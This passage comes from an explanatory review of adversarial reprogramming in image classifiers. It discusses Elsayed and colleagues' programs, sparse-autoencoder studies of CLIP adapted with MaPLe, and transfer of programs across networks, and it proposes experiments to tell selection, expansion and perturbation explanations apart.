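Elsayed and colleagues took their results as a sign that "dynamical reuse of neural circuits" should be practical. A circuit is a group of connected units that together compute something useful. They hoped such reuse would make systems more flexible, easier to repurpose, and more efficient because several tasks would share the same computation.

The experiments by Elsayed and colleagues show that the weights are reused, but reuse of circuits is a stronger claim. It requires a group of units that does the same identifiable job on digits as on photographs. On the expansion reading, there might be no such groups, only a great many units that each contribute a little. The researchers did not measure any hidden units, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

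In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked inside an adapted network. They studied the image side of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. They adapted CLIP with MaPLe instead of a border of pixels. MaPLe keeps the original weights frozen and adds trainable lists of numbers to the inputs and the first few layers of both the image network and the text network.

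Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites hidden activity in terms of a large dictionary of patterns. At the second-to-last of CLIP's 12 image layers, each patch of the picture has 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns these into 49,152 others, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original 768. Its training minimises

‖reconstruction − original‖² + λ × (sum of the dictionary activations)

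The second term penalizes activations, so the autoencoder represents each patch with only a few. Lim and colleagues interpreted each dictionary entry, or "concept", by looking at the images that activated it most. Some concepts responded to a dog's nose or yellow flowers.

Replacing the layer's activity with its reconstruction from the concepts tested whether the concepts mattered. ImageNet accuracy was 68.3% with the original activity, 64.8% with all the concepts, and 0.1% with none. Removing the concepts most active for each class lowered accuracy far more than removing randomly chosen ones.

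Then they counted which concepts were strongly active for each class in 11 datasets, before and after adaptation. The next table gives the averages per class for five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Active before and after | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
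| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Textures (DTD) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active concepts hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. Satellite images were the main exception, with about four new concepts per class.

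The conclusion fits the selection reading, but MaPLe, unlike a border, also adapts the text network, which changes the class descriptions that CLIP compares with the image. This is much like training a new last layer, so MaPLe can connect old concepts to new classes after the image network has finished. The 2018 program had to reach its ten labels through a fixed last layer, so it might have had to change the features themselves. The counts also show only whether a concept is among the most active, so they leave out smaller changes that could still decide between two classes.

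Experiments with pixel prompts give some evidence for the selection reading. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, trained a pixel pattern on pictures of flowers and compared the pictures with written descriptions of their attributes. For a picture of an artichoke, the pattern raised similarity to the description of the petals' colour and lowered similarity to the description of the stem and leaves. It also favoured descriptions of shape, which don't help to tell an artichoke from a globe thistle because both are large, round and spiky. The pattern thus strengthened some attributes at the expense of others, as the selection reading predicts. But the similarities are measured at the output, so they don't show whether the pattern switched attribute detectors on and off.

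Li and colleagues, using their one-pass method, reached a conclusion close to that of Lim and colleagues. They then trained the program and kept whichever version did best on held-out images. The untrained program was best in 78.6% of runs for ResNet-18 with an overlay, and in 72.7% for one version of CLIP. In most cases, then, the frozen features already separated the new classes as well as they did after a short period of training the program.

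On satellite images, with 16 training images per class, Cai and colleagues' trained prompts reached 88.5% accuracy on one version of CLIP, while the one-pass method reached only 82.3%. That gap would be consistent with the task needing new features. But on another version of CLIP, which uses a ResNet-50 as its image network, the one-pass method reached 82.9% and the trained prompts 72.2%. So whether existing features are enough depends on the network as well as the data.

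These results are consistent with both selection and expansion, since either would leave useful information about new classes in a frozen network's response. Comparing trained networks with randomly weighted ones could distinguish the two, but Li and colleagues tested only trained networks.

### Would a program work on a second network?

If different networks learn the same features, a program optimised for one might also work on another. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report testing this, so the closest evidence comes from what the programs look like and from universal perturbations.

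Elsayed and colleagues observed that programs for different tasks looked alike in some ways. Those for ResNets, for example, seemed to share a texture of broad, gradual changes in colour. This may reflect the ResNet design, but programs for untrained networks looked different, which suggests that the learned weights matter too. The researchers compared the programs by eye and did not measure their similarity.

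*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that universal perturbations generalise well across networks, especially those with similar architectures. The work on non-robust features gives a possible explanation: different networks learn the same predictive patterns because the patterns are in the data. These shared features might be enough for a universal perturbation, which succeeds if it causes almost any wrong answer, but not for a program, which has to produce ten particular answers.

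Networks could have very similar representations without sharing programs. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), and another does the reverse. The distance between cat and dog is the same in both, so their representations are identical under a distance-based measure. But a border that switches off the first unit removes the cat from one network and the dog from the other. Evidence that networks converge on similar representations therefore would not guarantee that programs transfer. The recurring edge filters are stronger evidence of shared detectors, but they are in the earliest layers, and a program also depends on all the later layers.

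The experiment would be simple, because the six networks from 2018 are public and their programs used the same ten labels. Trying every program on every other network gives 30 combinations. A program might separate the digits in a second network but assign them the wrong labels, so the experiment should also fit a new linear mapping. Fitting the same kind of mapping to digits with a grey border in place of the program would show how much of the accuracy came from the program.

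### Measurements that would separate the readings

Testing the other predictions requires measurements inside a reprogrammed network. The last grid of Inception V3, just before the averaging, is a suitable place and has 2,048 channels. One could replace each channel in turn with its average value over all digits and record how much the accuracy on digits falls. Doing the same with photographs would show what each channel contributes to the original task.

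If the selection reading is right, a limited group of channels should account for most of the digit accuracy, and these channels should detect something consistent in photographs, such as a curve or a contrast. If the expansion reading is right, the loss of accuracy from removing channels should be spread over many of them and unrelated to what they do with photographs. Removing 200 channels with a clear photographic meaning should then lower digit accuracy no more than removing 200 equally active others. Repeating the measurements in earlier layers would allow for the possibility that selection happens there and the later layers only mix the results.

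One can test the perturbation reading by calculating which pixel patterns the network is most sensitive to. The survey of adversarial attacks describes a method that builds universal perturbations from the singular vectors of a Jacobian matrix, which lists how fast each hidden number changes with each pixel. The leading singular vector is the pattern that changes the hidden numbers most for its size, the next is the most effective pattern perpendicular to it, and so on. The 100 most effective patterns span 0.04% of the border's 265,851 dimensions, so a random border would have about that share of its squared length in them. A much larger share for the program would mean that it relies on these patterns.

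Some excess is likely whichever interpretation is correct, because gradient descent follows directions in which the loss changes quickly. A second step is therefore necessary, in which one would remove the sensitive part from one copy of the program and an equally large part from elsewhere in another copy, then compare how well the classifier still reads digits with each.
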